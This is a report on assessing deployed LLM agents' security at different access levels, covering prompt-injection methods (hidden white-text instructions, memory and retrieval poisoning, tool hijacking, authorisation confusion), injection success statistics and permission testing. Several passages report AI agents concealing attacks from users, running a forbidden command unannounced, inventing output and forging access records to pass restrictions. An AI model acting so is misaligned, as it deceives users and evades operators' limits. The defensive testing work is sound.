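# Assessing the Security of Deployed LLM Agents With and Without Source Code

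## The parts of a deployed agent and the levels of access an assessor can have

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose and carry out actions, such as searching files, sending mail or running commands. The model itself only takes in and returns text, which other software has to turn into actions. A deployed agent is the whole system in use, including the model and the instructions, code, tools, credentials, memory and hosting that let it act. A security assessor tries to find out whether an attacker or an accident can make the agent do things its operator never meant to allow. The assessor may have only the access any user has, such as a chat window or mailbox, or may also have the agent's source code. What the code adds depends on which parts of the agent the assessor can see without it.

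Researchers increasingly call the software around the model the "agent harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components, including planning, memory, tools, permissions and logging. Orchestration code is a plainer term for the ordinary software in the harness, which builds prompts, reads the model's output, calls tools and checks permissions.

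An assessor learns rather little from evaluating the model alone, because an agent's behaviour also depends heavily on its harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 2% of tasks in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary evaluation by OpenAI, in which its models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside their assigned scope could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a research set-up. This figure comes from a single evaluation by the models' own developer, so the size of the effect may differ for other agents.

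### One request, step by step

Suppose a company runs an agent that answers customers' email about invoices. The agent can search the invoice database and send mail. A customer emails to ask for the March invoice.

The agent's input includes the customer's email, but the agent may also read attachments, earlier correspondence, database records and notes in its own memory. An outsider knows what they sent but has to guess what else the agent read.

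Next, the prompt builder, a piece of orchestration code, assembles the text that goes to the model. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents a harness that builds the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede any conversation) from six modules: an identity, stored memory, guidance on each tool, facts about the runtime environment, behavioural rules and skills. In the invoice agent, the prompt builder then adds the customer's email to instructions like these. The customer never sees the finished prompt, but the operator can if the system logs it. Someone with the source code can read the template and the rules for filling it, but not what the memory held on a particular day.

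The model now returns either a reply or a request for a tool, such as a search for invoices by customer number and month. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes such structured tool calls as the step from free-form suggestions to calls that a machine can execute. The model often runs at another company, so even the operator sees only its inputs and outputs. The orchestration code shows how the agent handles the model's output, but not why the model produced it.

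A parser picks the tool's name and arguments out of the model's output. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, a study of the code of agents that run on users' own machines, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's refusal of a dangerous request doesn't help if the parser strips out the refusal. To an outsider, the model would appear to have complied.

A guard, which is code that allows or blocks an action, should check the call before it goes ahead. For the invoice agent, a sensible guard would confirm that the invoice belongs to the person who wrote in. The permission check must run before the action, and Zhang and colleagues list running it afterwards as a possible fault. A sentence in the prompt asking the model to be careful is not a guard. Gertler and colleagues class such sentences as context that cannot enforce anything.

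They also keep permission rules separate from the sandbox, the technical boundary around the agent's files, network and processes, because either can fail while the other works. An agent can wrongly delete files inside a sound sandbox, and approval rules can't contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. An outsider usually can't tell which part blocked an action. If the invoice agent answers "I'm unable to do that", the model may have declined, the guard may have blocked the call, or the sandbox may have cut off the connection.

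If the guard allows the call, the tool dispatcher runs the tool with the agent's credentials. The model has no direct contact with the outside world. *SkVM* (2026) describes the harness as registering the tools and dispatching the calls. The result goes back into the context, and the harness calls the model again until the model gives a final answer. The invoice request needs at least two tool calls, one to find the document and one to send it.

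Sending the mail is a side effect, a change the agent makes outside the conversation. The customer can observe it because the mail arrives in their inbox. If the agent also wrote a note to its memory or sent a copy to a third address, the customer could not tell. The operator might find out from the log, the last stage of the request, if the developers chose to record those actions.

### Prompt injection, symptom and root cause

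In a second version of the email, a line of white text on a white background follows the request for the March invoice, with an instruction to attach another customer's invoices too. The agent attaches them.

The white line is a prompt injection, text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The attack works because the prompt builder's ordinary job is to join untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The *prompt injection* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the attack as exploiting this joining. The model only has to parse the text, so it can work even if a human reader can't see it, according to *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

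The symptom is the unwanted behaviour an assessor observes, here a message containing somebody else's invoices. The root cause is the defect whose removal stops the symptom and its variants. Suppose the guard checks that the agent may use the mail tool but doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the recipient. If the operator adds a line to the prompt forbidding such requests, the attacker's email might stop working, but a reworded version or the same words in an attachment might still get through. An ownership check would stop all of these. It would also stop the agent from sending a customer's invoices to someone else because the model mixed up two customers, with no attacker involved.

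MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind a public catalogue of software weaknesses, asks for the same separation in vulnerability reports. In MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance*, phrases like "gain privileges" or "execute malicious code" describe the result of an attack, while "missing authentication" names a weakness. A finding worded as "prompt injection exposes customers' invoices" gives the way in and the damage, and leaves the missing check unnamed. (The white line would still steer the model after the ownership check went in, so the agent may well have a second defect, with symptoms of its own.)

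### Levels of access

Security testers have long classified tests by how much the tester knows about the system. NIST's *Glossary* collects the usual terms, with the caveat that its definitions are not "official" or "preferred". It defines *black box testing* as testing without knowledge of the system's internal structure and implementation. Grey-box testing, listed under *focused testing*, assumes some knowledge, and white-box testing, listed under *comprehensive testing*, assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge".

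Those definitions don't specify what the knowledge consists of, so they need more detail when applied to agents. In a black-box assessment, the assessor interacts with the agent and observes it only as an outsider could. A grey-box assessment adds some inside information, such as internal traces, a list of tools or an architecture diagram, but no source code. In a source-informed assessment, the assessor tests the running agent and can also read its source code and configuration. In a source-only review, the assessor analyzes the code without testing the running agent.

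*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes source-informed assessment in full. Its auditor, typically a maintainer or an in-house security engineer, has the agent's code, configuration, prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and guards. The auditor can also run a copy of the agent in a controlled environment and watch its tool calls, logs and state changes.

The assessor's access can be much wider than the attacker's. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), IBM researchers tested an assistant that diagnoses and repairs bugs reported on GitHub. The team had the application code, an infrastructure diagram and an isolated running copy. The attacker they modelled could observe only the assistant's comments, its proposed code changes and any side effects visible from outside. The team judged that having the code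 sped up their work but was not necessary for it, though whether black-box access suffices is still disputed.

Source-only review usually means static analysis, in which a tool searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. Zhang and colleagues used static analysis with rules written for agents, and had to leave out resource-exhaustion attacks that show only at runtime. A deeper limit is that static analysis may flag code that is harmless in practice, because an attacker's input never reaches it or a guard blocks the call.

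*Agent Audit* (2026) reports that the static analyser it introduces, also called Agent Audit, detected 40 of the 42 vulnerabilities that annotators had marked in 22 code samples, with six false alarms. When Lv and colleagues ran the analyser on Langflow, a real application for building agents, they could not validate any of its findings as flaws, while their own source-informed method found 11. They compared the tools on only one application, and one of the tools was their own, so the numbers shouldn't carry much weight. Both results can still be right, because recognising code that looks vulnerable is easier than triggering a flaw in a working agent.

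### What counts as a trace

A runtime trace is a time-ordered record of a run, but assessors use the term for two kinds of record. Anyone can record what they sent, what came back, how long it took and which side effects they noticed. The operator can export a much more detailed trace from inside the agent, with data such as prompts and tool calls. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) makes the same distinction for investigations after an incident. It classes inputs, outputs, timing and externally observable behaviour as black-box evidence, and prompts, tool-call traces and serving logs as grey-box evidence. An assessor who accepts an internal trace from the operator is therefore doing a grey-box assessment, even without reading any source code.

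Some agents reveal a good deal to everyone. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested gave detailed feedback in its public comments even when an injection attempt failed. Such information is still black-box evidence, since any user could collect it.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

To a security tester, white-box access to an agent means access to its source code. The IBM team used the term for access to the assistant's application code and infrastructure diagram. People who audit AI models often use it to mean access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines white-box access as access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the values it computes on a given input) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), along with the ability to train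 it further. It puts source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, together with documentation, training data and deployment details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) follows the same scheme.

The boundary between black-box and grey-box access also varies between papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts seeing the model's chain-of-thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering) as grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) allows it at the black-box level.

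An assessor might have the invoice agent's entire code repository and its logs, but no model weights. Eykholt and colleagues would call that white-box access. Casper and colleagues would call the code outside-the-box, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who reserve "white-box" for weights and training data, would probably call the code and logs together grey-box. Because these labels differ, this report uses the term "source-informed", which describes what the assessor can read. The agent's orchestration code lacks a check on invoice ownership, and an assessor could find that flaw by reading the code, without examining the model.

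The table compares the four kinds of assessment at each step of the invoice request. The entries for source-informed assessment apply when the assessor has a copy of the agent that they can run and log, as in Lv and colleagues' set-up.

| Part of the agent | Black-box | Grey-box | Source-informed | Source-only review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What the assessor sent | Also retrieved text and memory, if the trace includes them | Actual inputs and the code that fetches them | The kinds of input the code accepts |
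| Prompt construction | Guesswork from replies | The finished prompt, if the trace includes it | Template, assembly code and finished prompts | Template and assembly code |
| Model output | The final reply | Intermediate outputs, if the trace includes them | Intermediate outputs | Nothing |
| Parsing | Nothing directly | Extracted calls and errors, if the trace includes them | Parser code and its results on real outputs | Parser code |
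| Guard | Refusals of unclear origin | Recorded decisions | The rules and their decisions in a run | The rules, as far as they are in the code |
| Tool call | Only what the interface displays | Tool list; arguments and results from traces | Calls, results and the tools' own code | The tools' code, where it is in the repository |
| Side effect | Those that land where the assessor can look | Also those in the trace | Observed effects, and code that shows where to look for more | Possible effects, none observed |
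| Log | Nothing | Whatever the operator exports | Logs and the code that writes them | The code that writes them |

Real engagements rarely match a single level of access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that access is often fragmented, so an investigator may have logs without the system prompt, or transcripts without the documents the agent retrieved. Source code also goes out of date. Gertler and colleagues note that a harness can change between releases, between runs, and even during a run if the agent edits its own tools and configuration. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers can also update a model without notice. An assessor who compares code with behaviour therefore needs to know which versions of the code, configuration and model were used in each test.

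## Testing the agent through its interface

An assessor with no inside information can still find serious flaws, because the harm is often visible from outside. For example, the invoice agent might mail one customer's invoices to another. Most of the effort goes into preparation, so that the assessor can tell a successful attack from an ordinary mistake.

### Preparing the test

The assessor first gets written permission from the operator. The permission should list the accounts and systems in scope, the dates, a spending limit and someone to call if a test goes wrong. The operator may not be able to give permission for everything the agent uses. For example, the invoice agent might use one company's model and another company's mail service, and both companies have their own rules on testing.

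The operator then sets up an isolated instance with invented customers, mailboxes that the assessor controls and credentials that give no access to real systems. The instance should run the same code, configuration, model and safeguards as the production agent, or the results may not apply to that agent. MiDojo, an open-source framework that Red Hat presented in August 2026, avoids rebuilding the agent by putting fake tools between the unmodified agent and the outside world. Each fake tool can forward a call to the real tool, insert an attack into the result, record what the agent did, or combine these. Installing this layer requires the operator's help, and its records usually count as grey-box evidence. If only the production service is available, the assessor can open two customer accounts and attack one from the other.

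Next, the assessor writes down who the attacker is and what that person can send and see. A stranger can email the invoice agent. A customer can also edit the name and address on their account, which the agent may later read from the database. This choice affects every number the test produces. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which the attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or web page. An indirect injection arrives in material the agent reads rather than in the user's request. NIST, whose AI centre worked on the study, also calls it agent hijacking. Competitors could read the whole conversation so far and knew the exact tool call they had to provoke. Real attackers rarely know so much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat the competition's success rates as an upper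 bound for single-turn attacks.

The assessor also lists every input the agent reads. An ordinary request to the invoice agent draws on emails, attachments, database records and memory, but the agent may also read web pages, tool results (including error messages) and messages from other agents. An outsider can check guesses about these inputs by putting a different harmless marker, a made-up reference number, in each one and asking a question that the agent can answer only by reading that input. If the number appears in the answer, the agent reads that input, but a missing number is inconclusive because the agent may have read it and left it out.

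Before attacking the agent, the assessor runs ordinary requests several times each and records the replies, side effects, timing and refusals. Agents often fail even without an attacker. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes one set of experiments in which an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B completed only 61.86% of its tasks when not under attack. If the invoice agent sometimes sends the wrong month's invoice without being attacked, the assessor needs to know that before blaming an injection for the error.

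### Running probes and judging the results

A probe is a single test input with a harmless goal, such as getting the agent to mail a fictional customer's invoice to the assessor. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues) sorts attacks on agents into 14 classes, all of which someone can attempt using only the agent's normal inputs. The table applies eight of these to the invoice agent.

| Class of attack | What the assessor does | Outside evidence of success |
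|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Asks in the email for something outside the agent's job | The forbidden document arrives |
| Indirect injection | Hides an instruction in an attachment, web page or database field | An action follows that the visible request didn't call for |
| State injection | Gets the agent to store a false rule in its memory | The agent applies the rule in a later session |
| Retrieval poisoning | Adds a misleading document to a collection the agent searches | The agent acts on the false content |
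| Tool hijacking | Steers a legitimate tool towards the wrong target | Mail or a network request reaches an address the assessor controls |
| Authorisation confusion | Claims to be a manager or another customer | The agent acts with that person's rights |
| Delegation attack | Passes an instruction through a second agent | The invoice agent carries it out |
| Denial of wallet | Sends a task that makes the agent loop or retry | Running time or the number of messages jumps |

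Puppala and colleagues ran their attacks on eight agent designs, all using the same model. On average, denial of wallet succeeded in 62% of runs and authorisation confusion in 54%, while attacks centred on the prompt succeeded in fewer than 20%. These averages are hard to reconcile with the study's own labels, according to which direct injection succeeded in at least 30% of runs on each of the eight designs. The list of attack classes is therefore more useful than the rates, as a reminder to test for runaway costs and false identities as well as hidden instructions.

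Each probe should start in a fresh session, unless it tests memory, and should differ from an ordinary request in only one respect. The assessor records the time, the exact input and whatever is known about the version. It also matters whether the attack reached the agent. MiDojo marks a run as "not applicable", rather than as a pass, if the agent never read the planted text. An assessor working from outside can check this by putting a harmless marker beside the planted instruction and asking the agent about it. If the agent repeats the marker but ignores the instruction, that is some evidence of resistance.

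The assessor judges an attack's success by its side effects. Before the test, the operator or assessor plants a marker, which is a record that no legitimate request would return, such as an invoice with a unique number for a customer who doesn't exist. If that number turns up in the attacker's mailbox, the agent has leaked it, regardless of what the agent replied. A web address that appears nowhere else can serve as a marker for network requests, since any visit to it must come from the test. Finding no marker is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the agent may have altered the data or sent it somewhere the assessor wasn't looking.

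The agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. In the competition, the organisers used a program to check whether the agent had made the harmful tool call and, in most scenarios, a language model to check whether its final reply revealed the attack. Roughly 16% of attempts got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, and in about half of those the reply also passed the concealment check. An assessor who read only the replies would have missed that half. Agents can also conceal actions when there is no attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document released with the model) describes a near-final version that fetched a web page with a command its instructions ruled out and didn't tell the user. Such cases are rare in ordinary work; Anthropic saw attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the uses it monitored.

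Red Hat's framework also gives a separate score for whether the agent completed the user's real task, because an agent that refuses everything would pass any injection test. PromptGuard, for example, is a filter that discards suspicious documents. In experiments that Help Net Security describes, it blocked one attack slightly more often than a rival defence did, but the agent using it completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

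### What an outsider can infer about hidden parts

Testers can also infer some things about the software behind the interface from the agent's replies and side effects. If a marker from Monday's email reappears in a fresh session on Tuesday, the agent has some kind of memory or searches old correspondence. If the agent refuses twenty differently worded requests with exactly the same sentence, that sentence probably comes from ordinary code, since a model would tend to vary its wording. If the agent ignores an instruction in the body of an email but follows it in an attachment, a filter may be checking the body but not attachments. Other designs could produce the same behaviour, so these inferences are hypotheses to test with further probes.

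It is useful to identify the model behind the agent because attacks transfer unevenly between models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on other models, those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. The 95 attacks that the organisers published had all succeeded against Qwen but failed to transfer to any closed model. If public attacks all fail on an agent with a strong model, that is therefore very little evidence that the agent is secure.

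*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a way to identify the model from the mistakes it makes when calling tools. The assessor asks the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a tool's argument, such as an identifier containing an invisible character. Models split text into tokens (the chunks they process) in different ways, and some splits make the string harder to reproduce. A strict tool rejects a malformed copy with an error message, and the agent tries again. One model may shorten the string and fail repeatedly, while another adds the missing formatting and succeeds.

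AgentTrace records the outcome of the first call and then the order of the repairs. Beforehand, the assessor runs each candidate model many times to estimate how often it produces each first outcome and how often one kind of repair follows another. For a new record, the method multiplies the probability of the first outcome by the probability of each repair given the one before it. It takes the logarithm, adjusts for length so that long strings of retries don't dominate, and sums the scores across all probes. It then identifies the agent's model as the candidate with the highest total.

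Zhao and colleagues tested six candidate models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B. They told the five models other than GPT-4o to pose as it. The method identified the right model 96.0% of the time with 50 probes, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one. Much of this accuracy comes from the order of repairs. When the method used only the first outcome, its accuracy fell to 66.8%, and it did no better than chance at distinguishing two sizes of the same model, which split text identically. A classifier based on writing style was right 29.6% of the time, because the instruction to pose as GPT-4o changed how the models wrote.

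The closed list of candidates is a serious limitation for an assessment, because the method always picks one of the six models it has profiled, even when the agent uses a different one. Every candidate also ran in the same orchestration code, and an assessor who doesn't know the real agent's parser and retry rules can't easily reproduce those conditions. The method needs strict tools, informative error messages and a view of the tool arguments, which many interfaces hide. Software that tidies up arguments before the tool receives them could remove part of the signal. The candidates are also old by the standards of late 2026, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their probes work on newer models.

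A much simpler approach is to ask the agent what model it is, what its instructions say and which tools it has. The answers suggest what to investigate, but they may be false. The five impostors in the AgentTrace experiment show that a developer can tell a model to lie about its identity, and a developer can just as easily give it false instructions to recite. A model can also make things up unprompted. Anthropic found cases in Opus 5's training where the model invented program output or claimed to have made checks that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. Repeating the question in fresh sessions helps a little, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

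Even if the agent recites its prompt accurately, it reveals only the text that the model received. The prompt may describe a tool that the operator has since switched off, or omit a check that the orchestration code makes. If the agent claims that it can delete invoices, the assessor can ask it to delete a dummy invoice and see whether the record disappears. The assessor needs a set of permission tests to find out everything that tool is allowed to do.

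### How many attempts to make

Language models usually involve some randomness, so an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works 2% of the time, an assessor who makes 50 attempts has a probability of 0.98^50, or about 36%, of missing the flaw. They would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

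The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt fails. If 40 independent attempts all fail, the bound is the success rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.05 gives p of about 7.2%, so 40 failures don't rule out an attack that works one time in fourteen. With 300 failures in a row, the bound falls to about 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

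A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can easily repeat the attack. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A stranger could send the invoice agent 100 emails in an afternoon, unless the operator limits or notices them.

Real attempts are seldom independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The reported rates are probably lower because they average easy targets with hard ones, and repeating an attack on a hard target adds little.

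Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show that attack success can vary widely between scenarios. In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. The overall average therefore understates the risk for an operator whose agent does similar work to that scenario. An assessor should report results for each task and type of attack, with the number of attempts, before giving any average.

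These bounds cover only the attacks tried and the version tested. Three hundred failed attacks using white text in emails give no bound for instructions in attachments, or for the same emails after the operator changes the model. A tester also learns little about other attacks by rewording one trick 300 times. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers trained two versions of the same model to resist injections, one on 7,132 working attacks found by an automated tool called PISmith and the other on 4,282 found by another, RL-Hammer. The PISmith version did worse against attacks it had never seen. At worst, those attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. The researchers attributed this at least partly to the tools reusing a few tricks in new words. Forty tasks is a small test, though the same pattern appeared in three of their four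 set-ups.

The attacker's ability to adapt also matters. The same researchers then trained agents on a more varied set of attacks, and off-the-shelf injections succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections over around 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 tasks. An assessor should therefore spend part of the budget on attacks that respond to what the agent does, and keep a fixed set for comparing versions. The assessor should also repeat successful attacks, because many failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models.

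### Injection success rates in 2026

The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the company that ran the competition. In results from December 2026, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models ranked just behind them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, was the most vulnerable at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

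These reports don't include success rates for single attempts. Gray Swan gives such rates for a competition it held in November, ranging from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to attack to 11.4% for the easiest, but they may mix injection with other attacks. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 is the fullest recent source that covers both single and repeated attempts. The table combines its results with those from December. In the coding, computer-use and browser rows, "single attempt" means the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the last column counts scenarios with at least one success.

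| Test | Model | Added safeguards | Single attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark, early 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | None | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Coding (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | Injection detectors | 0.18% | 4 of 40 within 200 |
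| Computer use (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 within 200 |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | Injection detectors | 0.25% | 1 of 14 within 200 |
| Browser (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 within 10 |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | Detectors and a filter on tool calls | 0% | 0 of 129 within 10 |
| Tracker, December 2026 (iAfrica) | Gemini 4 Argon | Not reported | Not reported | 2.3% within 15 |
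| Same | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not reported | Not reported | 94.3% within 15 |

Opus 5's 2.0% and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% are close, but may come from different versions of the benchmark. Anthropic used the version from early 2026, and Gray Swan has since released version 2.0. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. The coding and computer-use tests favour the attacker, who trained on the same scenarios and got 200 attempts at each.

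None of the 1,290 attack attempts in the browser test succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.2%. But attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it's safer to count the 129 scenarios. An attacker with ten attempts at each would then succeed in at most about 2.3% of scenarios like these.

Leading models have quickly become more resistant to prompt injection. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The second figure matches 11 of 14 scenarios, so the test was probably similar to the one in July in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that nobody can prevent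 prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

The broadest public evidence is still the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Most scenarios counted an attack only if the agent also hid it from the user, so these rates understate how often agents took harmful actions.

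Other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that, by mid-2026, only Anthropic had shown how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts. Older benchmarks have also lost much of their value. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and Anthropic has dropped one for the same reason. Different attacks can produce very different results. Working for the security company Alice, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in *ENT-IPI Bench*, and every one failed in most of the 147 scenarios. Alice is a commercial AI safety company, so it has some interest in alarming results.

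These figures help an assessor plan, although attacks on the invoice agent may succeed at a different rate because it has its own prompt, tools and guards. If its model resists attacks as well as Opus 5 did on Gray Swan's benchmark, where 0.2% of attempts succeeded, the assessor would need about 1,500 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Few assessors have the budget to do that for every input and every type of attack. It often makes more sense to assume that the model will eventually obey an attacker, and to find out what it could then do with its tools.

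## Establishing what the agent's tools are permitted to do

When an attacker controls the model's tool calls, the damage depends on what those calls can do. Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with three tools, which look up an order, change its delivery address and issue a refund. The assessor has two customer accounts, Ana's and Ben's, with one order each, and wants to know whether Ana can use the agent on Ben's order.

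### Declared tools and effective permissions

The agent might tell Ana that it can look up orders and change addresses but not mention refunds. Its configuration declares all three tools, though a declared tool may not work. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 19 issues in which developers had defined a tool but clients couldn't find it or use it properly. Ana may also be unable to use some working tools, because the shop might reserve refunds for staff.

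The effective permission is what a particular call can actually do. If Ana asks the agent to change the address on Ben's order and the address changes, the address tool's effective permission includes Ben's order, even if the tool's description mentions only the customer's own orders.

Developers often restrict which tools an agent has but leave the individual calls unchecked. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three agent toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three limit the list of tools, but none by default checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain was given a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the change went through. Developers can add the missing check themselves,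 so this weak default does not mean that every agent built with these toolkits has the flaw.

### Whose authority a call carries

A tool call can carry the identity of the user, the agent or a service account shared by several programs. If a user named Ana asks the agent for Ben's order and the call carries her identity, the order database can deny access. If the call carries the agent's identity or a shared one, the database receives the same identity whether Ana or Ben is asking, so other software has to check who owns the order. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it, which also leaves a clearer record of who did what.

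Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server offers tools and runs them when an agent calls them. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, point out that the systems behind the server receive only the server's identity. Some servers make no authorisation check. Many check once and reuse the result for every later caller, and a smaller number tie the permission to the caller who obtained it.

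An agent with broad authority can act for someone who lacks it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) describes the classic case, in which a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write debugging output to another file in the directory, and the compiler overwrote the file. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the equivalent for agents, in which an employee who can't open the personnel database asks for everyone's salary and the agent fetches the figures with its own access.

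An assessor without source code can look for cases where an agent has more authority than its user by making the same request with and without the agent. If a shop's website won't show a customer another customer's order but the shop's agent will, the agent is using authority that the customer doesn't have.

Using the requesting user's identity doesn't solve the whole problem, because an attacker's text may misuse rights the user has. Suppose a manager's login covers several hotels. While the manager is working on one of them, a malicious email tells the agent to fetch another hotel's reservations. The guard correctly finds that the manager may see both hotels' reservations.

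Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested this with eight model configurations. They call each customer whose data a shared system keeps separate, such as a hotel, a tenant. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, agents asked for data from outside the intended tenant 26 times. The tool's permission check worked as designed, and the tool returned the data all 26 times. Baig and colleagues express the data at risk as

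Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every t in E(p),

where p is the user, E(p) is the set of tenants that p may access, and Rows(t) is the data of tenant t. One successful injection can thus reach everything the user can, however narrow the user's request was.

Their remedy was to remove the tenant from the tool's arguments and take it from a signed credential, so the model could not name another tenant. In 12 of 56 trials, agents still got past the tenant restriction by forging the record of which tenants they could access, because the set-up let them write to it. The remedy therefore works only if agents cannot write to that record.

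### Building and testing a permission matrix

The assessor first lists the agent's tools, drawing on its replies, its visible side effects and, if the operator shares it, its configuration. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the company's testing product learned the names of all four tools of an in-house financial assistant through conversation alone. The assistant also returned three users' financial records when asked under the pretext of a forensic investigation. The company built the assistant and sells the testing product, so the case shows only that this can happen.

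The assessor next builds a permission matrix with one cell for each combination of tool, requesting user and record owner. With three tools, two users and two owners, the support agent's matrix has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. In half of them, the customers act on their own orders. These cells are controls, because if Ana can't change her own address through the agent, its refusal to change Ben's isn't evidence that ownership is being checked.

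*Securing the Agent* (2026) uses the same pairing on a larger scale, with 300 permitted queries and 300 queries for another tenant's documents. It calculates a leakage rate, the share of the second group that returned any forbidden text.

Before the tests, the assessor puts a different marker in each order's delivery notes to show whether the lookup tool leaks one customer's order to the other. After trying the address tool, the assessor signs in as Ben to check the order. The table gives invented results for tests on the shop's live service.

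| Tool | Ana asks about Ana's order | Ana asks about Ben's order | Ben asks about Ben's order | Ben asks about Ana's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Returned | Refused | Returned | Refused |
| Change the address | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Issue a refund | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The second row shows a missing ownership check, because each customer changed the other's address. If only Ana had succeeded, the assessor would first need to find out whether her account had extra rights.

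The refusals in the first row are less conclusive, since the model may have declined even if the tool has no ownership check. With the operator's help, the assessor can find out by sending the tool call directly, much as Mellafe Zuvic did with a fixed model output. If that call returns Ben's order to Ana, the model's refusals were the only protection.

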